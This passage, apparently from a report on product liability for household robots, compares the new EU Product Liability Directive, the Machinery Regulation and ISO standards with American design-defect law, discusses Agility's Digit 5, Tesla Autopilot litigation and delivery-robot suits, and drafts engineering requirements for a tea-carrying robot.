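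The Directive may also cover remote operation. A digital service counts as a component if the manufacturer controls the service and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. A voice assistant is one of the official examples. A company that has people steer its robots through difficult chores might be providing such a service. However, the Directive does not apply to services as such, and no court has yet decided whether it covers remote operation by people.

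### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. The first part resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it concerns what people may demand, not what they predict. According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, the standard is what the public at large may expect. A visiting child's claim therefore does not depend on what the owner had read about the robot's limits.

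A court must consider all the circumstances. Article 7 lists nine, and these matter most for robots:

- the product's design, presentation and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale
- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it
- when it left the manufacturer's control
- the safety requirements that apply to it
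- the needs of the people it is meant for

Like Wade's factors, the list has no weights. It also omits cost and safer alternatives, and courts applying the similar wording of the 1985 directive disagreed about whether those matter. In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a car whose side airbags had inflated when the driver swerved onto the verge, allegedly causing a stroke. The court asked which safety measures had been technically possible and reasonable when the car was sold, which is close to the risk-utility test. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before any screening test existed. The English judge, applying the same European rules, held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it was irrelevant whether the supplier could have avoided the infections. A later English judge rejected such a strict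 approach, and the new Directive does not settle whether cost and safer alternatives matter.

Under the Directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes misuse, such as that caused by lapses of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A maker that printed "do not carry hot liquids near children" in its manual would therefore have little protection from liability if the robot still accepted an order to do so.

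### Unexpected behaviour

Under Recital 32, people may legitimately expect the algorithms of a product that learns to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer whose design lets a product develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable when that behaviour injures someone.

The recital probably means that a maker cannot defend a dangerous robot by pointing out that nobody predicted its behaviour. A broader reading, under which the maker would have to pay for every injury that emergent behaviour causes, is less likely to prevail. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but cannot override its articles, and the articles still require a defect. The recital also forms part of a discussion of how to assess defects. If the robot in the tea case swung its kettle at a child because of a reflection, the court would ask whether the public may expect a robot not to do that, regardless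 of whether the maker had predicted it.

The rule on learning also covers new features, so it applies to robots such as NEO whose maker adds skills through updates, even if the robot's policy does not learn inside the home.

### Control after sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defence when the defect lies in software or a related service that it still controls, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates, which for most home robots is their whole working life.

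If a September update makes a robot bought in January carry kettles too close to children, the maker is liable for the resulting harm. It may also be liable if it learns of such a fault and leaves the old policy running. Recital 51 states that the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, and it mainly discusses security updates, so courts will have to decide how far liability for leaving a known fault uncorrected extends. Releasing a better policy does not in itself prove that the old one was defective, which removes one reason for a maker to hold back an improvement. An owner who ignores an available safety update weakens their claim.

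An update or continuous learning that substantially changes a robot can make it legally a new product from the date of the change, which starts a new ten-year period for claims. A robot sold in November 2026 under the old law might come under the new one if its maker later taught it to cook.

### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This was often hard because courts in many European countries have traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's documents. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form. In the tea case, that could mean a readable account of the robot's logs, the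 version of the policy it was running, and the maker's tests with hot drinks. Reed Smith warns companies that in many member states the evidence they have to disclose may include advice from their in-house lawyers.

A court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has been told to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
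- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The official example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A robot arm that breaks a seated guest's nose should also qualify, though spilled tea is less obviously a malfunction. The injured guest would not face the obstacle in *Coates*, where the American court refused to infer a defect because the car was still available for inspection.

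The child's lawyers would probably rely on a fourth presumption, for complex cases. It applies when a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, even after disclosure, but can show that the unproven point is likely. Machine learning is one of the listed reasons for finding a case complex, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can then rebut the presumption with evidence.

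The presumption helps claimants most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be almost certain of a fact to accept it as proven. In American courts, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show only that a defect is more likely than not. The presumption may therefore do little more than lower the standard of proof for German claimants to the one that already applies in California. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the presumption easier to invoke, according to Reed Smith, but it is unclear whether the Directive permits this.

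### The development-risk defence

A maker also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so the maker's own ignorance does not count. Unlike American evidence about the state of the art, this defence concerns only whether the defect was discoverable, so it does not protect a maker that knew of a danger but had no way to fix it.

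The relevant period for deciding whether a defect was discoverable includes the time when the maker still controls the product. Suppose researchers publish a test in 2028 that reveals dangerous behavior in a policy sold in 2027. From then on, a maker that can still update its robots would struggle to argue that the behavior was undiscoverable.

The English blood case suggests a further limit on the defence. The judge refused to apply it because doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, even though they could not tell which bags. Robot makers similarly know that learned policies sometimes fail in unfamiliar rooms, but they cannot predict which movement will go wrong next. A maker would reply that the court should consider the particular fault, so the defence, like foreseeability in American law, raises the problem of how specifically to describe the fault.

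Member states can remove the defence. Finland has done so for all products, and Germany only for genetically engineered ones. A manufacturer could therefore owe compensation for the same defect in Finland but not in Germany.

### The tea robot in Europe and California

In the invented figures for the tea robot, holding still when a person approached cost $100 and prevented $200 of expected harm. A robot without this precaution would probably be defective in both places. A European court could reach that result by either route, because the precaution was reasonable and the public may expect a robot not to walk up to a toddler with an open kettle.

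If the robot held still and a child was scalded anyway, a Californian jury applying the risk-benefit test should find for the maker, because no further precaution was worth its cost. A German court would probably agree. A court that followed the reasoning of the English blood case could still find a defect if it thought the public was entitled to expect robots that never scald toddlers. Such a ruling would bring European law close to the enterprise liability that Keating favours.

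Other differences do not all favour the European child.

| Issue | Under the Directive | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that the design was bad | The child must prove a defect or qualify for a presumption | The maker must justify the design once the child shows that it caused the burn |
| A danger nobody could have discovered | A defence in most states | No defence under the usual reading of *Barker* |
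| A danger introduced by an update | The maker is liable while it controls the software | The maker is probably liable, but it is unsettled which date applies to the design |
| A careless parent | The maker owes the child full compensation | The maker may owe only its share of damages for pain and suffering |

The last difference can be large. Suppose the child's losses are $500,000, of which $300,000 is for pain and suffering, and the parent was 30 per cent to blame. In California the maker would owe

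$200,000 + (0.7 × $300,000) = $410,000.

Under the Directive it would owe the whole $500,000, though national law might let it recover part of that from the parent.

European judges also give written reasons, and member states must publish the final judgments of their appeal courts in product liability cases. The European Commission will collect these judgments in a public database. A designer could eventually learn from them why, for example, one metre of clearance was too little, which an American verdict would not show. The first judgments about robots are probably years away.

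### Breaking and following safety rules

When legislators or regulators set safety rules for a product, American courts treat those rules as a minimum. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If a robot's charger violated an electrical rule and started a fire, the robot would be defective, but the violation would not help the claim of a child whom the robot had scalded. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of a defect.

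Compliance is also evidence, but it rarely decides a case. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980), a four-year-old girl reached across an electric stove and her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but Minnesota's highest court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, including $1 million in punitive damages. Under the federal Consumer Product Safety Act, following the Act's safety rules does not relieve a company of liability.

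In the United States, following a federal standard sometimes protects a maker from liability. Texas presumes that a maker is not liable if it followed a mandatory federal standard for the risk that caused the harm, although a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. A federal rule can also displace state liability law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Makers of home robots can't yet use either argument for most accidents, since no federal standard covers how these machines should behave.

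Most robot standards come from private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and companies follow them voluntarily. American courts usually let jurors hear whether a product met such a standard, but neither compliance nor noncompliance settles the case. Pennsylvania courts are less receptive, and in 2023 the state's highest court upheld a decision to exclude a scaffold maker's evidence of compliance in a strict liability case.

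In the EU, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory requirement, but not if it departs from a voluntary ISO standard. Compliance exempts the maker from liability only if obeying the law caused the defect.

### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. Unlike a directive, a regulation applies directly, without national legislation. It requires makers to assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it, and that assessment must cover foreseeable changes in the behaviour of machines whose control logic evolves. The control systems of such machines must also meet three conditions:

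- They must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- They must allow the machine to record data about the safety decisions its software makes, and keep that data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first condition suits a robot that welds car doors, but a general-purpose robot has no such fixed task or space. The maker could define the task as "household chores" and the space as the whole home, but the condition would then exclude almost nothing. If the maker listed the permitted chores instead, the robot would lose the versatility that buyers want.

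The recording requirement could have more practical effect. According to the Directive's recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. A maker that left out this equipment could therefore lose a case about spilled tea even if no one showed what was wrong with the robot's movements.

The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether that includes a vision model that engineers train once and then freeze. The Regulation might not cover home robots at all, because it excludes many electrical household appliances that come under other EU laws.

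If a home robot falls outside it, the General Product Safety Regulation still requires the maker to sell only safe products. The Directive's recitals mention that regulation as a source of mandatory safety requirements. But this duty is no more precise than the legal test for a defect, so a claimant could hardly prove a breach without first proving that the robot was too dangerous.

### What the ISO standards measure

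ISO's technical standards contain the numbers that the legal rules leave out.

| Standard | Robots covered | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installations | Force and pressure on the body, speed, distance from people, stopping time |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including household servants | Speed, force, stopping, stability while moving or carrying a load |
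| Draft ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Stability, falls, stopping without toppling |

ISO 10218 limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body if it shares space with workers. The limit is 65 newtons for the face and 140 for the chest, and most parts of the body have a higher limit for brief impacts. These values come from an earlier ISO specification, which drew on tests of when pressure became painful for healthy adults, so they are poor guidance for toddlers. They also concern accidental contact, so a designer cannot use them to decide how firmly a robot should hold someone. A robot lifting a 70-kilogram man out of a bath must support almost 700 newtons. ISO 10218 excludes household use and lifting people.

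The industrial rules also offer a way to calculate how far a moving robot must stay from a person. In simplified form, the distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C*,

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ the robot's reaction time, *T*ₛ its stopping time, *B* its braking distance, and *C* an allowance for measurement errors and outstretched arms. The usual assumption is that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds, and takes 0.4 seconds and 0.1 metres to stop, and the allowance is 0.2 metres, then

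*S* = (1.6 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.2) + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.36 metres.

The formula ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it, so it does not settle whether the tea robot should stay one metre or two from a toddler. A stationary robot arm is usually harmless, but a toddler can still pull at a stationary kettle, and the water may slop out when the robot brakes.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is more relevant to home robots. It covers servant robots that fetch and carry, and it leaves many limits for the maker to set after assessing the risks. Robots that balance on two legs need different rules for stopping, because cutting the power makes them fall. The draft ISO 25785-1 addresses that problem, but only for industrial settings.

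A robot that hands a mug of boiling water to a toddler who asked for tea could still meet every limit on contact force, speed, stopping and stability, because none of these measurements shows whether it should have handed over the mug. ISO 13482 comes nearest to addressing this, because it requires makers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. Makers can do this by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can cause. However, the standard provides no test of whether a decision was sensible and sets no acceptable error rate.

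### Agility's Digit 5

In September 2026, the Oregon company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that shows what a maker can achieve with measurable safety functions. Earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, but Digit 5 works near people without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It detects people with new sensors and AI algorithms, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds alert people when it is about to move, and a software-based safety control directs its response.

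Sitting down is a sensible solution to the balance problem because a seated robot doesn't have as far to fall. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* (heise online) describes how an earlier Digit's emergency stop addressed part of this problem by keeping the motors powered until the robot could halt without toppling. For Digit 5, the company is adding a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors (Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, 2026). An outside sensor could detect a worker behind a shelf before the robot's cameras could.

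It will be difficult to show how reliable these safety functions are. Engineers often require an industrial robot's safety functions to have no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would rule out only rates above roughly one per 22,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. Most of those hours must also have come from older models behind barriers, because Digit 5 does not ship until 2027. The usual failure rates also mainly cover faulty components and circuits. A detector with perfect hardware can still mistake a crouching worker for a box, so the company would need to test the detector's recognition separately.

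Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so its robots could be among the first humanoids to come under both the new Directive and the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, a worker hurt by a rival humanoid without such detection could cite Agility's Digit 5 as evidence that a safer design was feasible, if the rival was sold late enough for the comparison to be fair. In Europe, the existence of a better product would not be enough by itself to prove a defect.

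Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, believes that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Some of Digit 5's safety features would transfer to the home, such as its ability to detect people and to stop without falling. But a warehouse manager can limit Digit to moving bins and parts, where stopping or sitting when someone comes close is nearly always acceptable. A home robot that has lifted an elderly man halfway out of the bath can't safely sit down or just stop while holding him.

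## What liability has taught designers so far

Technical standards give engineers forces, speeds and distances to measure. Lawsuits could in principle provide similar guidance, because American courts have been judging product designs for more than half a century. The evidence on whether they have comes from interviews with manufacturers, studies of research spending and patents, and a few lawsuits over robots and automated cars.

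### Interviews with manufacturers

For *Designing safer products*, Eads and Reuter (1983) interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers and reviewed the legal and scholarly literature. They concluded that liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or market pressure did, but gave engineers very little guidance. The message was "Be careful, or you will be sued", with no indication of how to be careful or how careful to be. They attributed this to the loose connection between good design and liability, since a company could design a product well and still lose in court.

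Ten years later, engineers and managers described similar problems at a symposium published as the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994). Its organisers had found that the liability system's unpredictability was a major problem for many companies. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), also from RAND, calls American product liability "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism".

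Company officials have an obvious reason to call the law arbitrary, but their complaint that it is vague is credible because juries give no reasons and most cases settle. Product safety officials may also overstate the law's influence, because the threat of lawsuits helps justify their jobs.

### Research spending and patents

*Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reviews the few large statistical studies of whether liability discourages innovation, as companies often argue. The earliest, by Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared liability insurance costs with research spending at large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Companies with higher expected liability costs generally spent more on research relative to their size, and the relationship turned negative only when those costs were very high. Viscusi and Moore estimated that, at the average level of liability costs, liability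 raised research spending relative to company size by 15 per cent. The effect came mainly from research into products rather than manufacturing processes, so they inferred that companies were paying for safer designs.

Galasso and Luo explain this pattern with a simple model. A company expects profit *b* from a product, the product injures someone with probability *r*, and each injury costs the company *H* on average. The company chooses how hard to work on a new product (N) to replace its old one (O). If *x* is the chance that the work succeeds and the work costs *x*²/2, the most profitable choice is

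*x* = (*b*ɴ − *b*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ɴ)*H*.

Suppose a new robot would raise a company's profit from 0.4 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cut the probability of injury from 0.3 to 0.1. Without liability, the company gains 0.1 by developing it. If the company must pay 0.5 for each injury, the gain doubles to 0.2, because expected liability falls by 0.1. But if the new robot would instead raise the probability of injury to 0.5, the same liability reduces the gain to zero and the company drops the project. Liability therefore shifts research towards safer products, provided that the company knows which product is safer, which the maker of a learned policy often does not.

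The liability of a product's users can also affect what gets invented. In a study of 1985 to 2005, Galasso and Luo found that when states capped some of the damages that patients could win from doctors, patents for medical devices fell by about 15 per cent. The fall was largest in fields where patients were most likely to sue. They suggest that doctors who faced less liability risk wanted fewer devices that would help them avoid accidents. Similarly, people might pay more for a safe home robot if a guest it burned could sue them.

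Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants shows how liability can do damage. In the late 1980s, patients began to have serious problems with jaw implants made by Vitek, a leading producer. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants unconnected with the lawsuits to patents for other medical devices. Both had been rising in parallel, but after 1990 implant patents fell substantially behind. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of such materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant.

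A company that licenses a learned policy to a small robot maker could end up in DuPont's position. If the robot maker went bankrupt after a serious accident, the victims would sue the licensor, whose fees might be tiny compared with its legal costs. But the licensor would have a weaker case for an exemption than DuPont had, because it would have trained the part of the robot that chose the dangerous movement.

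These studies measure research and patents, not injuries. They suggest that moderate liability makes companies work harder on safety, but they do not show that the resulting products hurt fewer people or that any engineer learned from a lawsuit what to change.

### Whether the safety is worth the cost

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that liability adds little safety to many widely sold products. If buyers know a product is dangerous, the maker loses sales even without a lawsuit, and regulators can deal with many of the dangers that buyers overlook. Polinsky and Shavell found little evidence that liability had made small aircraft, cars or a childhood vaccine safer.

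They also consider the system expensive, estimating that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar victims receive. Prices rise to cover both these costs and damages for pain and suffering, so some people go without products that would benefit them. They add that most victims already have some insurance.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They think the evidence is too thin to show that liability has no effect on safety. Regulators often lack staff and information, and buyers may learn about a danger only because someone sued. They also object to judging the law solely by its effects on safety, prices and compensation. In their view, it exists partly so that an injured person can hold the responsible company to account, which an insurance payment does not do.

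Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning supports liability for home robots in 2026. Few buyers can judge how a robot will behave around a toddler, and no federal standard covers that behaviour. Market pressure also does little to protect visitors, who did not choose the robot. Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability would be stronger if independent testers published reliable injury rates and regulators set rules for household robots.

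### Henderson's argument about interdependent designs

James Henderson, who later drafted the Third Restatement's design rule with Twerski, doubted in 1973 that courts could judge most designs. *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices* argued that design is a "polycentric" problem, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's term for a problem in which changing one part affects all the others. A thicker roof pillar may protect a driver in a rollover, but it also blocks some of the view and adds weight, which affects braking and fuel use.

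A trial settles one issue after another. This works for questions such as whether a traffic light was red and how fast a car was going, but the right thickness for the pillar depends on the view and the brakes, so a court cannot sensibly decide it before considering them. Henderson thought courts could handle a designer's inadvertent mistakes, because they could compare the product with what the designer intended. He thought they needed standards from a legislature or a regulator to judge deliberate trade-offs, because otherwise they would be redesigning the product themselves.

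Courts reviewed deliberate design choices anyway. They kept the task manageable by considering one change at a time, such as adding the missing grab bar in *Campbell*, and in many states by requiring the plaintiff to describe a specific alternative design. Henderson helped write that requirement into the Restatement, so he evidently came to believe that courts could review some deliberate choices. When a change has serious side effects, as with Ford's yielding seat in *Mikolajczyk*, judges generally let each side's experts describe them and let the jury weigh them against the benefits.

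Henderson was too pessimistic about courts' ability to decide these cases, but he was closer to the truth in doubting that their decisions would give engineers a standard. Terri Soule won her case against General Motors, but the verdict did not establish how strong a wheel bracket must be. Henderson's description of design choices as interdependent also fits a learned policy better than it fits a car, because retraining the policy to carry kettles more safely may change how it does everything else.

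### Industrial robots

Factories have used robots for decades. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent injured workers from suing their employers, which gives them a reason to sue the robots' manufacturers instead. According to Hubbard, these suits have generally failed.

In *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling for the robot's maker. The federal workplace safety agency had cited the employer for removing the robot's safety devices. The plaintiff argued that the robot did not meet a national safety standard but could not show that this had caused the injury. The court did not require safety devices to be hard to remove, though a designer might draw that lesson from the case. Its reasoning mainly concerned causation, and because the opinion is unpublished, it carries little weight as precedent.

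*Bynum v. ESAB Group* (2002) offers even less guidance. A jury found for the manufacturer and the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the verdict, but an engineer cannot safely copy a design just because one jury found for its maker.

Hubbard suggests that manufacturers win partly because it is easy to design for safety in a factory, where a fence or an automatic stop prevents most injuries. If so, the maker of a home robot, which cannot work behind a fence, has less reason to expect the same success. Hubbard also mentions an older machine that serves hot drinks, the vending machine. In *Valencia v. Crane Co.* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling for the defendant over a vending machine's hot chocolate. But a vending machine doesn't move around, so the case has little bearing on a robot that carries hot drinks near small children.

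### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida Autopilot case is the closest an American jury has come to judging a general-purpose robot. Autopilot relied on trained models to interpret camera images, shared control with an inattentive owner, and injured people who had never agreed to use it.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. The driver, George McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles an hour. In the three months he had owned the car, it had shut off Autopilot 23 times because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

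The plaintiffs' experts proposed three changes:

- Autopilot should have worked only on the kinds of road it was designed for. The manual limited its steering function to highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road.
- A camera should have checked that he was watching the road.
- The car should have braked for hazards outside its lane.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could find the design of Tesla's Autopilot defective. She cited evidence that the design made drivers complacent, and that Tesla made this complacency more dangerous by letting them use Autopilot where it knew the system was unlikely to work. However, she decided only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

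The jury's verdict in August came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The verdict does not show which of the three changes the jurors thought Tesla should have made. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the whole verdict must be set aside if even one of the theories given to the jury lacked sufficient evidence, which suggests that the jurors did not decide on each theory separately. Jurors' answers on a verdict form can also reveal little. The *Special Verdict Form* from another Autopilot suit, over the death of Walter Huang, has a yes box and a no box for whether the car failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected.

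A plaintiff claiming a design defect does not need to find a rival product that has every proposed improvement. Tesla argues that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts could not name one with all three features. One of those experts told the jury that he drove a Model S and considered it the best car he had ever had, but a good car can still have a design defect. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted drivers to using it on suitable roads, which makes their first proposal the strongest of the three.

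The plaintiffs' proposal about braking is weaker. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups to support Tesla's appeal, warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for dangers that do not exist, and another car may then hit it from behind. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it. The plaintiffs' lawyers described the systems as "highly interdependent". Henderson had this kind of problem in mind, and the verdict does not resolve it.

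A robot maker can take two requirements from the case. The robot should enforce any stated operating limit that it is able to enforce. If its logs show an owner repeatedly defeating a safety feature, it should restrict that owner's use rather than just repeat the warning. Bloom's ruling or the evidence she described supports both requirements, but a designer could not infer either from the verdict alone. Neither includes a numerical threshold, such as how many warnings an owner may ignore before the robot refuses a task.

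Federal accident investigators raised the requirement about roads before lawsuits did. In 2017, they recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit automated driving to the conditions it was designed for, so engineers could have learned of the problem eight years before the jury's verdict. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal car safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention.

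The case also shows that a careless user is less likely to win a verdict than someone else the product injures. Because the jury blamed McGee more than Tesla, most states' rules would have left him with nothing if he had been the plaintiff, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The same may be true of home robots, with injured guests in a stronger position than careless owners.

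Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was pending in August 2026, and the court seems not to have ruled by early December. A published opinion on the design claims would be more useful to engineers than the verdict, even if Tesla won.

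### Settled Autopilot suits

Tesla has settled most of the other fatal Autopilot cases before a jury verdict. In September 2026, it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 miles an hour in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother (凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)). Tesla's engineers may have learned a good deal from the investigation, but the terms are confidential, so engineers at other companies cannot tell what Tesla paid, whether it accepted any criticism of the design, or whether it changed anything.

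The judge in that case had already ruled that the plaintiffs could pursue a claim that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and had called the name itself misleading. That ruling is fairly clear guidance for a company's marketing department, but it does not help engineers decide when a car should brake for a fire engine.

### Delivery robots

Starship Technologies operates small wheeled robots that deliver food on pavements and university campuses. In July 2026, Trudy Perez sued the company over an accident at Arizona State University in 2023, when she was 73 and working as a parking attendant. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), she alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. She says the fall fractured her spine. The police report recorded a cut on her arm and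 described the robot driving away and then reversing a second time. Starship gave the police the robot's video.

Requiring a robot to check that nobody is behind it before it reverses seems simple. A tester could move a dummy behind the robot at different speeds and count the collisions. The second reversal suggests that a robot that has hit someone should also stay still until its sensors or an operator have established where that person is. The Cruise car in San Francisco also did its worst damage by moving again after a collision.

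No court has endorsed either rule. Both come from one side's allegations and a police report, and Starship may show that the accident happened differently. The suit alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely, so the case may be decided on the company's conduct rather than the robot's design. A lawyer interviewed by KYMA said that Arizona requires a person to monitor such robots remotely. If an operator was controlling this one when it reversed, designers might learn little about its software from the case.

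A cyclist in New Jersey alleges that another robot hit him, and he intends to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company (Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). Engineers at other companies can test for both kinds of collision now, without waiting for a court to explain what Starship should have done. That explanation could take years, and it may never come if the case settles.

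## Turning the legal tests into engineering requirements

Engineers would not need to wait for verdicts if they could derive requirements directly from the legal tests. The table below is an attempt to do this for the robot that carries tea past a toddler. The figures in the sample wordings are invented.

| Legal concept | Form of requirement | Sample wording | Test | What remains open, and who could settle it |
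|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations test | Hard prohibition | The robot never pours hot liquid on a person sitting still in plain view. | Staged scenes with dummies, where one failure blocks the release | Number of failure-free scenes needed (maker) |
| Risk-utility test | Cost-justified precaution | When carrying an open vessel above 60 °C, the robot holds still and level if a person comes within 1 metre. | Child-sized dummies approach at walking and running speed | Temperature and distance (standards body); tolerated failure rate (regulator or maker) |
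| Reasonable alternative design | Testing and record-keeping duty | Before each release, engineers compare the new policy with the best rejected version and record why they chose it. | An auditor repeats some of the comparisons | How much worse a safer version may be at other chores (maker) |
| Manufacturing defect | Hard prohibition | The robot does not move unless its software matches the released version. | Testers corrupt a file and restart the robot | Permitted sensor error (maker) |
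| Malfunction doctrine | Record-keeping duty | The robot saves its sensor data, policy version and random numbers for a minute before and after any spill. | Engineers replay a staged spill from the record | How long to keep records (regulator) |
| Foreseeable misuse | Operating limit | The robot carries hot liquids only when an adult asks. | Adults and children give the same order | How reliably it must recognise a child (standards body) |
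| Warning defect | Operating limit with a spoken warning | Before carrying anything hot, the robot warns that it may not notice a small child. | New owners explain the warning in their own words | Share of owners who must understand it (standards body) |
| Foreseeability of emergent behaviour | Testing duty | Each new policy passes the hot-liquid tests in 50 kitchens absent from its training data. | Trials in real and simulated kitchens | Number and variety of kitchens (standards body) |
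| Duty to warn after sale | Monitoring duty | Staff review every reported spill within a week and warn owners if the risk is substantial. | An auditor submits a mock report | Spill rate that triggers a warning (regulator or maker) |

The manufacturing-defect row is nearly complete because the maker's own design is the standard. In the other rows, the law suggests what kind of requirement to write but doesn't specify a number.

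Regulators have supplied a few numbers. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that six seconds in water at 60 °C can give an adult third-degree burns, which is a reasonable basis for the temperature in the table. Where it applies, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for one year. Standards bodies have formulas for stopping distances in factories. The maker has to choose the remaining numbers, and a jury can later reject its choices.

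### From one injury to a rule for every situation

A jury judges one injury after it has happened. Suppose one jury finds a robot defective because it kept walking with a kettle as a toddler approached, and another finds a robot defective because a visitor came near and it froze while lifting a man out of a bath. Both verdicts may be right, but they don't establish what the robots should have done instead. An engineer still has to write a policy that handles both situations and everything in between, such as a robot on the stairs with a kettle and a toddler holding its leg.

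Jurors also know which way the toddler went, whereas the robot had to act on a prediction, perhaps a 2 per cent chance that the child would reach the kettle. A robot that stopped for every risk that small might be useless, but jurors find that harder to appreciate after seeing photographs of a burn.

Accidents are a biased sample of a robot's behaviour. The jury in a trial over a scald does not see the thousands of trips on which nothing happened, or the spills that a sudden stop would have caused. An engineer who made the robot more hesitant after every verdict would eventually cause other kinds of injury. It would be better to treat the verdict as an accident report, add the accident scenario to the robot's tests, and check that the corrected policy still passes all the earlier tests.

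### When a precaution becomes worth its cost

The risk-utility test can produce a threshold, but only after someone has estimated the quantities in it. Suppose a precaution costs *B* per robot and prevents a share *q* of scalds. If each scald causes a loss *L*, the robot lasts *T* years and the scald rate without the precaution is *r* per robot-year, the precaution is worth its cost when

*r* > *B* ÷ (*q* × *T* × *L*).

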